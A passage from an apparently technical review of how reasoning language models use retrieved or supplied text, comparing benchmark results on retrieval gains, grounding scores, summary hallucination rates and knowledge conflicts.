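- AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition
- GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics
- LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems scored by running the code

The retriever used each question's text as its query, and the three best documents went into the prompt. Each model answered each question eight times, with up to 32,000 tokens per answer, and the score is the average.

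Retrieval improved the ordinary models' low accuracy modestly but fairly reliably. The reasoning models started much higher and gained little, and in several settings retrieval made them less accurate, with the smaller ones losing the most.

The paper's main experiment shows how large the losses can be. It tested three reasoning models without ordinary counterparts, and compared CompactDS with Google results dated 2023 or earlier. LCB stands for LiveCodeBench, which is split into two sets of releases.

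| Model | Passages | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LCB V1–4 | LCB V5–6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 0.461 | 0.350 | 0.806 | 0.427 | 0.220 | 0.211 | 0.413 |
| | CompactDS | 0.356 | 0.312 | 0.818 | 0.319 | 0.208 | 0.172 | 0.364 |
| | Google | 0.483 | 0.351 | 0.838 | 0.383 | 0.246 | 0.228 | 0.422 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | None | 0.470 | 0.392 | 0.841 | 0.438 | 0.318 | 0.266 | 0.454 |
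| | CompactDS | 0.454 | 0.333 | 0.846 | 0.458 | 0.292 | 0.258 | 0.440 |
| | Google | 0.501 | 0.422 | 0.864 | 0.452 | 0.235 | 0.231 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 0.789 | 0.586 | 0.905 | 0.669 | 0.387 | 0.465 | 0.634 |
| | CompactDS | 0.604 | 0.388 | 0.899 | 0.602 | 0.267 | 0.284 | 0.507 |
| | Google | 0.795 | 0.767 | 0.919 | 0.678 | 0.382 | 0.426 | 0.661 |

CompactDS passages lowered the score in 15 of the 18 comparisons, while Google results raised it in 13. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.789 to 0.604 with CompactDS but was 0.795 with Google. On AIME 2025, it lost 20 points with CompactDS and gained 18 with Google. A model that couldn't use retrieved text would not improve with Google results, so much of the damage must depend on which documents it gets.

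Google's search results failed mainly on coding problems, where two of the three models lost accuracy on both sets. These problems are long and full of format specifications and examples, so they probably make poor search queries.

The AIME figures are imprecise because each year has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. If the effect of the passages varies between problems with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Qwen3-32B's 18.5-point loss is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The losses on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, which have more questions, make the AIME loss more credible.

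### Newer and older comparisons on the same kinds of task

Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, found much milder effects with stronger models. They tested GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash with passages from CompactDS on AIME 2025–2026, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Of the nine scores, five rose, three fell and one stayed the same, and the largest loss was 3 points. Both the retriever and the models differed from those Wu and colleagues used, so it isn't clear which change explains the milder effects.

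Some of the other collections lowered scores sharply. With passages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, gpt-oss-120b fell from 70.7% to 34.3% on GPQA-Diamond. Random passages left its score unchanged, so extra text alone was not the cause. But the other two models lost only about half a point each with StackExchange, and gpt-oss-120b's large drop could be partly technical, for example if many of its answers reached the 16,000-token limit. The experiment included no ordinary counterpart to any of these models, so it can't show whether ordinary models respond better to documents than reasoning models do.

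An older matched comparison, in *Search-o1* (2025), points the other way from the pilot study. The models could issue their own searches while working. The ordinary Qwen2.5-32B did about as well on GPQA this way as with standard RAG, and it got worse at mathematics and coding. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored higher on most tasks than it did unaided or with standard RAG. But its average over five datasets was slightly below its unaided average, so the result isn't a clear success for retrieval.

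### Passages written for each problem

Web documents might fail to help because reasoning models use text badly, or because the documents contain little that is useful. To separate these explanations, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write a paragraph for each problem in the pilot study and replaced the CompactDS documents with it. A factual paragraph gave definitions, formulas or theorems. A procedural paragraph described how to break down that type of problem, what plan to follow and how to check the result. Neither kind could contain the answer or any intermediate computation.

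Both kinds of model improved. The table shows the average gain over the three benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Pair | Ordinary, factual | Ordinary, procedural | Reasoning, factual | Reasoning, procedural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7 | 11.4 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.2 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.1 | 12.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

In the two smaller pairs, the reasoning models gained about as much as their counterparts, despite starting higher. The distilled Llama model, which lost 10.8 points on GPQA-Diamond with CompactDS documents, gained 15.0 with a factual paragraph. This is hard to explain if reasoning models are generally unable to use context.

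QwQ-32B gained far less than Qwen2.5-32B. Most of its gain came from GPQA-Diamond, where it improved by 6.5 points with factual text and 7.6 with procedural text. On AIME it lost 1.3 and 2.3 points, each equal to less than one problem.

Procedural text helped more than factual text in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The advantage was often tiny. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the distilled Llama model gained 15.0 points from facts and 15.1 from procedures. The advantage was largest for the distilled Qwen model on AIME, which gained 16.7 points from procedures and 9.6 from facts. This result led the team to build Reasoning Memory, a system that retrieves short procedures instead of documents.

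The comparison between factual and procedural paragraphs is fairly well controlled, because the same model wrote both at similar length. The comparison with CompactDS is less controlled, because GPT-5.2 wrote the paragraphs with access to the question and at a length of 100 to 200 tokens, so relevance, length and style all changed at once. GPT-5.2 is also much stronger than any of the models tested, and its choice of theorem can suggest a solution even if the paragraph never states one. The gains are best read as what an unusually good retriever might achieve.

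### How much does a higher starting point explain?

A model that already gets most questions right has fewer errors for retrieved passages to correct, as the gain formula shows. Arabzadeh and colleagues tested this kind of help by retrieving pieces of another model's worked solutions. On AIME, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 53.3% to 80.0% and GPT-5 from 86.7% to 91.7%. Gemini's gain was more than five times as large, but it corrected 57% of its errors and GPT-5 corrected 38%, so most of the difference disappears when gains are measured as a share of errors.

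The same adjustment works less well for the Llama pair in the controlled test. With factual paragraphs on GPQA-Diamond, the ordinary model gained 22.3 points and the distilled one 15.0. The distilled model started at 42.7%, so its gain equals about 26% of its errors. The ordinary model is unlikely to have started below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, so its error rate was at most 75%. Correcting 26% of those errors would have raised its score by at most 19.6 points. The difference in the number of errors therefore explains at most 4.6 points of the 7.3-point gap. The rest could come from a real difference in skill, or from the distilled model's remaining errors being on harder questions.

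Having few errors left to fix is an even less likely explanation for QwQ-32B, at least on coding. Factual paragraphs raised its LiveCodeBench score by 0.4 points, compared with 17.8 for Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B was probably far from a perfect score, since Qwen3-32B, a newer reasoning model of the same size, got more than half of the LiveCodeBench problems wrong in the main experiment. More plausibly, QwQ-32B's remaining failures had little to do with missing definitions or theorems.

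Models that start with lower scores can still gain less from retrieval. On AIME, procedural paragraphs raised the distilled Llama and Qwen models by 9.0 and 16.7 points, but their ordinary counterparts by only 2.9 and 1.2. The ordinary models had more errors to fix, but they were probably too weak at mathematics to carry out the plan they were given.

Having few errors to correct can explain why a model gains little or nothing from retrieval, but its score can fall only if retrieval makes some of its correct answers wrong. Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.789 to 0.604 with retrieval, so the passages must have made at least 23% of its correct answers wrong, and more if they also corrected some wrong ones. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* also reports that some models scored higher with the question alone than with a full set of relevant and distracting documents.

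A loss still doesn't prove that reasoning models are more easily misled, because a model with fewer correct answers has fewer to lose. An ordinary model that got 10% of the AIME problems right would lose only 2.3 points at the same 23% harm rate, and correcting 3% of its errors would make up for that.

This argument fails for the distilled Llama model on GPQA-Diamond, however, because it started at only 42.7% and still lost 10.8 points. If its ordinary counterpart had the same rescue and harm rates and started at 25%, the passages would have to correct at least 15% of its wrong answers and spoil at least 46% of its right ones to keep its score from falling. Rates that high seem unlikely, even though guessing on multiple-choice questions makes answers change often. If the ordinary model gained on this benchmark, as ordinary models generally did in the pilot study, the reasoning model probably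 handled these documents worse.

The weak form of the claim has decent support on these tasks, and there are signs of a real deficit with poorly matched documents. But these tasks are a poor guide to most uses of RAG. A competition problem contains all the data needed to solve it, and the model is usually missing a method, which general documents rarely supply. Someone who asks a company's assistant about its travel policy needs a fact that the model can't derive, and a good passage states it.

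### Factual questions that need several documents

Chen and colleagues provide the closest matched test on factual questions. They ran Qwen3 models of three sizes with thinking on and off, with and without retrieved passages, on four datasets of multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine facts from different places. They scored answers by F1, a measure of how far the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct one. Subtracting the closed-book F1 from the F1 with passages gives these retrieval gains, in points:

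| Model | Thinking | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultiHop-RAG | MuSiQue | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 14.6 | 10.7 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| | On | 16.0 | 19.6 | 7.2 | 23.6 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 20.5 | 26.1 | 8.3 | 20.6 | 18.9 |
| | On | 14.1 | 19.9 | 5.4 | 17.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 20.6 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 18.1 | 14.1 |
| | On | 14.3 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 22.0 | 15.6 |

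Passages helped in every case. The average gain was 15.5 points with thinking on and 15.1 with it off, even though thinking had raised the closed-book score in all 12 comparisons. The gain from passages was larger with thinking on in 5 of the 12 comparisons, and the final score was higher with thinking on in 10.

The exception was MultiHop-RAG, where thinking reduced the gain at every size. Chen and colleagues suggest that this dataset's passages already suit multi-step questions, so more reasoning only leads the model away from the direct answer. The final scores differed by at most 2.2 points.

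Like any comparison of thinking modes, this test can't show the effect of reasoning training. It also measures net gains, so a higher rescue rate could mask a higher harm rate. Still, if long reasoning generally caused models to fail to use retrieved facts, these averages should show some sign of it.

The same paper's trace labels, described earlier, cover 500 HotpotQA questions. GPT-4o-mini classed 58.8% of the traces as context-grounded (based on the passages), 39.0% as knowledge-reconciled (also using the model's own knowledge) and 2.2% as ambiguous.

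Chen and colleagues report that reconciliation usually occurred when the passages were irrelevant, so the 39.0% is not an override rate. The model's output would state that a passage didn't mention the subject of the question, then turn to information from its training. That is often the right response to a failed search. Measuring how often it was wrong would require combining these labels with sufficient-context labels and the correctness of each answer.

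LIR³AG, the system that came out of this analysis, is designed to get the benefit of context-grounded reasoning without a reasoning model. GPT-4o-mini discards irrelevant passages, puts the rest in the order needed for the argument and turns them into numbered steps. Qwen3-8B then answers from those steps with thinking off. This setup scored higher on all four datasets than Qwen3-32B using ordinary RAG with thinking on, for example 46.4 against 41.0 F1 on MuSiQue. Chen and colleagues report that it used 98% fewer output tokens and 58.6% less running time on average than reasoning models.

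However, much of the improvement probably comes from GPT-4o-mini. With the retriever removed, the system still scored 29.3 on MuSiQue, while Qwen3-8B alone scored 10.9, so GPT-4o-mini seems to have been supplying facts as well as arranging them. When Qwen3-8B did the arranging, the system scored 34.4 on MuSiQue and 63.4 on MultiHop-RAG, compared with 37.9 and 61.3 for Qwen3-8B with thinking on and ordinary RAG. Selecting and ordering evidence beforehand can replace some of what thinking does, but these results don't show that it is generally better.

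Turning thinking on also improved most models' closed-book accuracy on factual questions in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. You, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective*, found that thinking raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 39.0% to 47.8% on Chinese multi-hop questions. On the single-step questions used to build the benchmark, the same model gained 5.3 points and Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell slightly. Thinking seems to help mainly with combining facts, which would also explain why it remains useful once the retrieved passages have supplied them.

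You and colleagues also tested retrieval on 100 of their questions, using the built-in search of five commercial configurations. Accuracy rose by about 9.5 points on average. Kimi and Wenxin, which they ran with and without deep thinking, gained relatively little. The retrieved pages often lacked the relevant information, and the models then refused to answer questions they had answered correctly without retrieval. A tester who sees a loss on factual questions should therefore check for refusals before concluding that the passages confused the model.

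Retrieval can also cause large losses on factual questions. In *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026), retrieved passages raised Qwen3-4B's share of exactly matching answers from 14.2% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but lowered it from 26.1% to 14.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Yet every Qwen3 model that Chen and colleagues tested gained at least 10 points of F1 on that dataset. The difference suggests that the retriever, prompt and scoring can matter more than whether the model reasons before answering.

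### Clinical notes

In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) switched reasoning and retrieval on and off independently in a task where accuracy depends on staying close to the supplied text. Each model read a conversation between a clinician and a patient and wrote a SOAP note, a standard medical record with sections for the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. The test used 326 conversations from three datasets. The main score averages seven automatic measures of each note's similarity to a reference note.

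| Model | Reasoning off, no retrieval | Reasoning off, retrieval | Reasoning on, no retrieval | Reasoning on, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.454 | 0.484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 | 0.517 | 0.494 | 0.506 |

Retrieval raised the score in all six comparisons. Reasoning lowered it in all six, though only GPT-5.4 lost much. GPT-5.4 gained more from retrieval with reasoning on (3.0 points) than with it off (1.2), while the other two models gained slightly less (1.2 against 1.5, and 1.2 against 1.9). These differences are too small to show that reasoning changes the benefit of retrieval, because the 95% confidence intervals are about one point on most scores and three or more on GPT-5.4's reasoning runs.

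The retrieval in this experiment also differs from ordinary RAG. The system fetched one note from a different consultation as an example of style and structure, so the note contained no evidence about the patient. That evidence was in the conversation, which every model received in every condition. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether reasoning models fail to use retrieved facts, but the penalty for reasoning is relevant to how well they use supplied text.

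That penalty should be interpreted with caution. Faisal gives each dataset equal weight, so a third of the score comes from just 10 consultations, where GPT-5.4 lost 8.8 points without retrieval. It lost 3.3 points on the largest dataset, which has 250 synthetic conversations. The score is also based on similarity to a reference note, including its wording and layout, so a faithful note in a different style would score badly.

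Two language models that judged the notes against the conversation, partly on faithfulness, also scored GPT-5.4's notes lower when it reasoned, by 0.82 and 1.08 points on a five-point scale. With the example note in the prompt, the gaps shrank to 0.49 and 0.66. The example could teach the model only style and structure, so part of the original gap probably came from the form of the notes rather than a failure to use what the patient had said.

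## How much of the answer comes from the supplied text

In long answers, several reasoning models have added more material unsupported by the supplied text than ordinary models have. Much of this material is true. Few of the comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning. Tests with one-word answers can't detect such additions because they leave no room for them.

### Counting the supported sentences

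*Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of an answer the context supports, with a framework called CoPE. GPT-4o first splits the answer into atomic sentences, each stating a single fact. An entailment model then rates how well the context supports each sentence, from 0 to 1, and any sentence rated above 0.7 counts as contextual knowledge (CK). Everything else counts as parametric knowledge, even a new inference that the answering model drew from the context. The CK score is the percentage of atomic sentences that count as contextual, making it a version of the grounding score described earlier.

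Suppose the context gives James Armstrong's dates and record at Mississippi State, and a model writes five atomic sentences about him:

| Atomic sentence | Does the context entail it? |
|---|---|
| Armstrong coached the Mississippi State women's soccer team. | Yes |
| He coached the team from 2019 to 2024. | Yes |
| His teams won 62 matches. | Yes |
| The university is next to the city of Starkville. | No: the context doesn't mention this |
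| His teams drew 28 matches. | No: the context gives 18 |

The CK score is 100 × 3/5, or 60. The sentence about Starkville adds a harmless fact, while the sentence about 28 draws contradicts the context. CoPE counts both the same way, so a low score doesn't show which kind of problem an answer has.

To check the scoring, the team built answers from ten context sentences and five sentences about unrelated topics. The correct score was 66.7, and CoPE's average for English was 66.9. But the sentences a model adds to real answers are usually about the same topic as the context, so they are probably harder to classify.

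In the main experiment, six models received up to 50 sentences from a Wikipedia article and the prompt "With this information, tell me about", followed by the topic. Scores rose with the number of sentences. In English, they levelled off at about 70 to 75 for most of the non-reasoning models, but at only about 55 for the reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-235B.

A smaller test used 20 topics with 20 context sentences each. The team also made a false version of each context by swapping names of people and places. The table shows the English CK scores.

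| Model | Reasoning model? | True context | False context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 72.11 | 69.40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 76.29 | 64.97 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | No | 76.32 | 66.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 73.13 | 68.27 |
| o3 | Yes | 49.58 | 46.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 55.30 | 52.85 |

With true contexts, the reasoning models scored at least 16.8 points below every ordinary model. When the context was false, their scores fell by about 3 points, compared with 3 to 11 points for the ordinary models, so they didn't seem unusually likely to reject false text.

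Small score differences in this test mean little. o3 scored 55.75 when the first half of the context was true and the second half false, about 6 points more than when all of it was true. There is no obvious reason for this, so chance could easily move a score by several points. Chance is much less likely to explain a gap of nearly 17 points.

### Other reasons for a low score

Something other than reasoning may explain why the reasoning models scored lower, because no two of the six models differ only in whether they reason. Qwen3 models can run with thinking off, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but Tao and colleagues didn't include that run.

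The prompt also allowed outside knowledge. Someone who asks a model to "tell me about" a topic may want more than the supplied contexts contain. When told to use only those contexts, Llama 3.2 90B scored 75.86 with 50 sentences, up from 70.45. Some of the behavior CoPE penalizes is therefore a reasonable reading of the request.

A long answer can lower the CK score even when the model uses all of the context. For example, if the context has 20 sentences, a model that restates 6 of them and adds 2 facts of its own scores 75. A model that restates all 20 and adds 20 facts of its own scores 50, even though it uses more than three times as much of the context.

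Something like this may have happened with o3. Tao and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models drifted from the context because their answers were longer, but they report answer lengths only for GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B. They gave the reasoning models a limit of 2,048 tokens and the others 1,024. They also found that unsupported sentences cluster towards the end of answers, especially when the context is short. We'd expect this if models use up the supplied facts and then keep writing.

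The team also measured the answers' accuracy with a version of FActScore, which calculates the share of an answer's claims that a reference source supports. Answers with higher CK scores were more accurate. Among answers with low CK scores, the reasoning models' answers were less accurate than the larger ordinary models' answers, so some of the reasoning models' additions were probably false. But the contexts and the reference source both came from Wikipedia, so a sentence that the context entails would nearly always pass the accuracy check. Part of the link between CK scores and accuracy therefore results from the test's design.

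### Early text and step-by-step prompts

A high CK score can hide the fact that a model ignored most of its context. A model that repeats one supplied sentence and stops scores 100. CoPE therefore also measures recall, separately for each quarter of the context:

*recall = answer sentences that this quarter entails / sentences in this quarter*

All six models drew most heavily on the first quarter of the supplied text and least on the last, and reasoning did not remove the bias. A sentence's position seems to matter in itself, and not just because Wikipedia articles tend to put the important facts first. When the team shuffled the context sentences for 450 questions, recall changed by only about 5%. On short questions, most of the models Cao and colleagues tested did best when the most relevant document came last, so the bias towards early text may be specific to open-ended answers.

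Tao and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompts, which tell an ordinary model to work step by step before answering. They conclude that these prompts make models use the context less. Recall did fall substantially, but Llama 3.2 90B's CK score rose slightly, from 70.45 to about 73, so a larger share of what it wrote came from the context.

The answers probably included fewer of the supplied facts mostly because they were shorter. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the English answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B were only about a quarter to a third as long as without it. The prompt asked for the reasoning and the answer in a single reply, and the reasoning used up much of the token limit. An operator who needs full coverage should check the length of the final answer before concluding that the reasoning itself caused the omissions.

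### DeepSeek-R1's summaries

A summary is a stricter test because it should contain only information from the source. In early 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported that 14.3% of R1's summaries contained unsupported statements, compared with 3.9% of V3's. Vectara used the roughly 1,000 articles from its public leaderboard and its own detector, HHEM. The company sells hallucination detection, and it also argues in its posts about R1 that HHEM works better than other methods.

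A follow-up post, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, compared four pairs:

| Pair (ordinary model first) | Unsupported summaries, ordinary model | Unsupported summaries, reasoning model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% | 16.1% | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.9 |
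| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0.5 |

The reasoning model did worse in every pair. The DeepSeek and Qwen gaps are far too large to be chance, but the OpenAI and Google gaps could be, at about nine and five articles in a thousand.

The size of the DeepSeek gap depends heavily on the judge. When Vectara had pairs of general-purpose language models judge the same summaries, R1's rate was 3.1% to 4.4% and V3's was 2.0% to 3.0%, which shrank the gap from 10.4 points to between 1.1 and 1.4. For OpenAI's models the order reversed, with o1 about half a point better than GPT-4o.

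Vectara then tested whether R1's reasoning traces caused the problem. It put R1's trace for each article into V3's prompt and told V3 to use the trace to write a concise summary. V3's rate was 3.3%, about the same as its usual 3.9%. When Vectara instead told V3 "Let's think step-by-step", the rate fell to 1.5%.

R1's traces didn't make V3 write unsupported summaries, which is decent evidence against the idea that extra reasoning automatically makes an answer less faithful to its source. R1's reasoning training could still be a cause, because it changed R1's weights, and R1 may respond to its own trace differently from how V3 responds to the same text in a prompt. Running R1 with an empty trace would have tested this more directly.

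### Harmless additions and contradictions

To find out what R1 was adding, Vectara randomly picked 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. Five people read the summaries and marked unsupported content as "benign" (FaithBench's term) if a reader would accept it anyway.

| Human judgement | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with unsupported content | 46 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
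| Benign | 33 | 7 |
| Not benign | 13 | 12 |

R1 had 27 more unsupported summaries than V3, and 26 of those were benign. In this sample, the two models were almost equally likely to write something a reader would object to. The sample can't give overall rates because it includes only articles on which HHEM rated the two models differently, and Vectara warns that R1's benign share may be inflated. Still, it is the best available evidence of what R1 added.

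The benign additions are mostly small. An article about the film *Rio* didn't mention that it was animated, and R1's summary did. Another article gave case numbers for a disease without naming it, and R1 supplied "COVID-19".

A third addition is more debatable, because whether it is harmless depends on what the reader will do with the text. The article said that police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 wrote that they had found cannabis. That is very likely right, and a newspaper reader would probably welcome it, but a lawyer summarising a police statement would not, because the statement doesn't identify the plants and the case may depend on what they were.

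A contradiction is wrong in both settings. If the article puts recoveries at 73,000 and the summary puts them at 37,000, general knowledge can't justify the difference. The "not benign" group can also include invented details that the source neither supports nor contradicts. To find out how dangerous a model's errors are, a tester should count benign additions, other unsupported details and contradictions separately.

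This distinction probably explains much of the disagreement between HHEM and the other judges. Vectara compared each method with the human readers:

| Method | Agreement on R1's summaries | Agreement on V3's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 88% | 70% |
| Model judge with a simple question | 14% | 63% |
| Model judge told to think step by step | 17% | 67% |
| Model judge told to check each sentence | 78% | 62% |

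The readers counted benign additions as unsupported, but the simpler model judges mostly did not flag them. Checking sentence by sentence caught many more of them.

These results are weaker support for preferring HHEM than Vectara suggests. The readers found unsupported content in 46 of R1's 50 summaries, so a judge that flagged every summary would have agreed with them 92% of the time, more often than HHEM did. HHEM's own labels also determined which articles went into the sample. The two agreement rates together imply that HHEM missed at least 12 of the 19 V3 summaries in which the readers found a problem, so V3's published rate of 3.9% is probably too low.

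### Newer models

In late 2025, Vectara replaced the leaderboard's articles with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Under the new prompt, models must use only the passage, infer nothing and leave out their own knowledge. The request therefore can't explain a model's additions, as it could for o3 in the CoPE test.

Rates rose for most leading models. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model.

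These figures suggest that capable reasoning models still add material when instructed not to, but they don't show that reasoning causes this. The models differ in size, training and writing style, and the scores again come from HHEM. A leaderboard also gives only one rate per model, so a summary that adds one harmless adjective counts the same as one that reports the opposite of a court's ruling.

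A different judge can again change the models' ranking. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives GPT-4o a rate of 15.85%, well above the later R1 version's rate on the same leaderboard. However, FaithJudge often passes benign additions.

Newer tests vary the amount of reasoning within a single model. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gave models a description of a small artificial world or a log of a computer session and asked questions about it. The prompt contains the evidence, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model reads it correctly rather than what the model remembers. The correct answer to some questions is that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

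One log shows a program that loads training data only to count the examples and then saves a model file without doing any training. If asked whether the saved file contains updates from training, a reasoning model that relies on what such programs usually do would wrongly answer yes.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers at each reasoning budget. The gridworld is a simulated set of rooms with objects, doors and hazards.

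| Model | Budget | Computer logs | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 20.8 | 7.2 |
| | Low | 19.7 | 8.1 |
| | Medium | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| | High | 16.1 | 8.0 |
| | Maximum | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| | Low | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| | Medium | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| | High | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| | Extra high | 4.7 | Not tested |

On the logs, reasoning helped both models. Sonnet made a third fewer errors at the maximum budget than with no reasoning, and GPT-5.5's error rate fell by more than half at the lowest budget. Part of the improvement from no reasoning to the lowest budget may come from a higher token limit, because Liu and colleagues generally allowed 256 tokens without reasoning and about 16,000 with it. That can't explain why Sonnet kept improving from the low budget to the maximum.

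In the gridworld, reasoning made almost no difference overall, but Sonnet got worse on questions about the effects of an action or a hazard, such as which tiles a flood will cover next. Its error rate on these questions rose from 19.7% without reasoning to between 24.0% and 27.1% with it, while GPT-5.5's stayed between 24.5% and 25.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate states. This is a plausible explanation for Sonnet's result, but working out consequences incorrectly is different from ignoring the text.

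They also suggest that reasoning makes models less willing to say that the evidence is insufficient, but the evidence for this is mixed. On questions about the logs where that was the correct answer, GPT-5.5 did worse with reasoning than without it at three of its four reasoning budgets, by two to four questions out of about 104. It did better at the high budget, and Sonnet did better at every budget.

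HalluWorld answers follow a fixed format, so a model can't add harmless details. Its results therefore don't conflict with Vectara's. A model could read a log more accurately when it reasons and still put more outside knowledge into a summary.

### Is reasoning the cause?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, looked for proof that better reasoning comes at the cost of factual reliability, which for them includes both truth and support from a given source. They required a comparison in which a single change had two effects:

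*change in reasoning ability > +margin, and change in factual reliability < −margin*

Researchers must choose the margins beforehand so that trivial differences don't count. The statistical uncertainty must be small enough to establish both effects. If they change something at answering time, both runs must use the same model and otherwise the same settings. If they change something in training, both models must start from the same base and differ only in that training choice.

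Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found none that met this standard, even after dropping the requirements about margins and uncertainty. Their collection isn't exhaustive, but they searched specifically for comparisons of this kind.

The evidence on supplied text has the same weakness. DeepSeek-R1 reasons better than V3 and wrote more unsupported summaries, but the two models had different data, rewards and later training. When Vectara kept V3 fixed and added R1's traces, the rate of unsupported summaries didn't rise. HalluWorld varied only the reasoning budget and token limits for each model, and errors on the logs fell with more reasoning. Faisal's clinical-note experiment comes closer to showing harm from reasoning, but its scores mixed faithfulness with style.

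The training recipe also seems to matter for closed-book hallucination, which is a separate problem. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that R1 answered more factual questions correctly than V3, but most distilled models did worse than the models they were trained from. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports higher hallucination rates for reasoning models, but no rise when they reason for longer.

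Yu and colleagues stress that a failure to meet their standard leaves the trade-off unresolved and doesn't show that reasoning is harmless. So far, some reasoning models, especially R1, have added more to what their sources said than some ordinary models have. This evidence doesn't justify operators rejecting a model because it reasons, or expecting it to stay closer to the source with its thinking turned off.

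A fairly cheap experiment would settle much of this for any model that lets users turn thinking on and off. The model would summarise the same documents in both modes, under a prompt that forbids outside knowledge, and people would sort the unsupported statements into harmless additions, other unsupported details and contradictions. Running a set of reasoning problems in both modes would show whether thinking had improved the model's reasoning.

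## When the passage contradicts what the model believes

In a knowledge conflict, a model must choose between the passage and its own knowledge, which summarizing rarely requires, and its answer shows which one it followed. In most recent tests, models follow the passage, and DeepSeek-R1 followed false passages exactly as often as its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. But the rates depend heavily on how the tester writes the false passage and on what the prompt asks for.

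### How testers create a conflict

The tester first has to establish what the model believes. *Task Matters* counts an answer as a belief only if the model gives it under several wordings of the question and rejects the alternative. Without this check, the tester can't tell whether a model that adopts a false answer had an answer of its own.

The simplest way to make a false passage is an entity swap, which replaces the correct name in a real text with another name of the same type. The rest of the text still describes the original entity, so its details may not fit the new name. A language model can also write a fluent passage around the wrong answer, with details that all agree.

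In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) uses this difference to reconcile two well-known results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped entities in passages and found that models kept their own answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages, and models adopted the false answer about 96% of the time. The explanation is plausible, but the two teams also used models from different years, and Jeripity Venkata didn't test both kinds of passage on the same questions.

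Random swaps can also produce absurd claims. In one of Jeripity Venkata's own false sentences, Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, is the father of the American politician Rand Paul. If a model rejects that claim, we learn little about how it would treat an outdated web page.

*Task Matters* varies the implausibility on purpose. Suppose a model believes that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction blames the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one blames a dance party. The test told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from memory. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its belief, 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible and only 33.7% when it was plausible. The same model can therefore look robust or easily misled, depending on the passage. ("Accuracy" here means sticking to the earlier belief, since the source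 questions have more than one acceptable answer.)

### DeepSeek-R1 with false and irrelevant passages

Marjanović and colleagues tested R1 and V3 on 100 questions from Natural Questions, using correct, incorrect and irrelevant passages. The correct passages came from the dataset, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the others.

| Passage | What the percentages count | V3 | R1 | R1's average response, in tokens |
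|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Responses containing the correct answer | 69% | 70% | 199 |
| Incorrect | Responses containing the passage's wrong answer | 78% | 78% | 219 |
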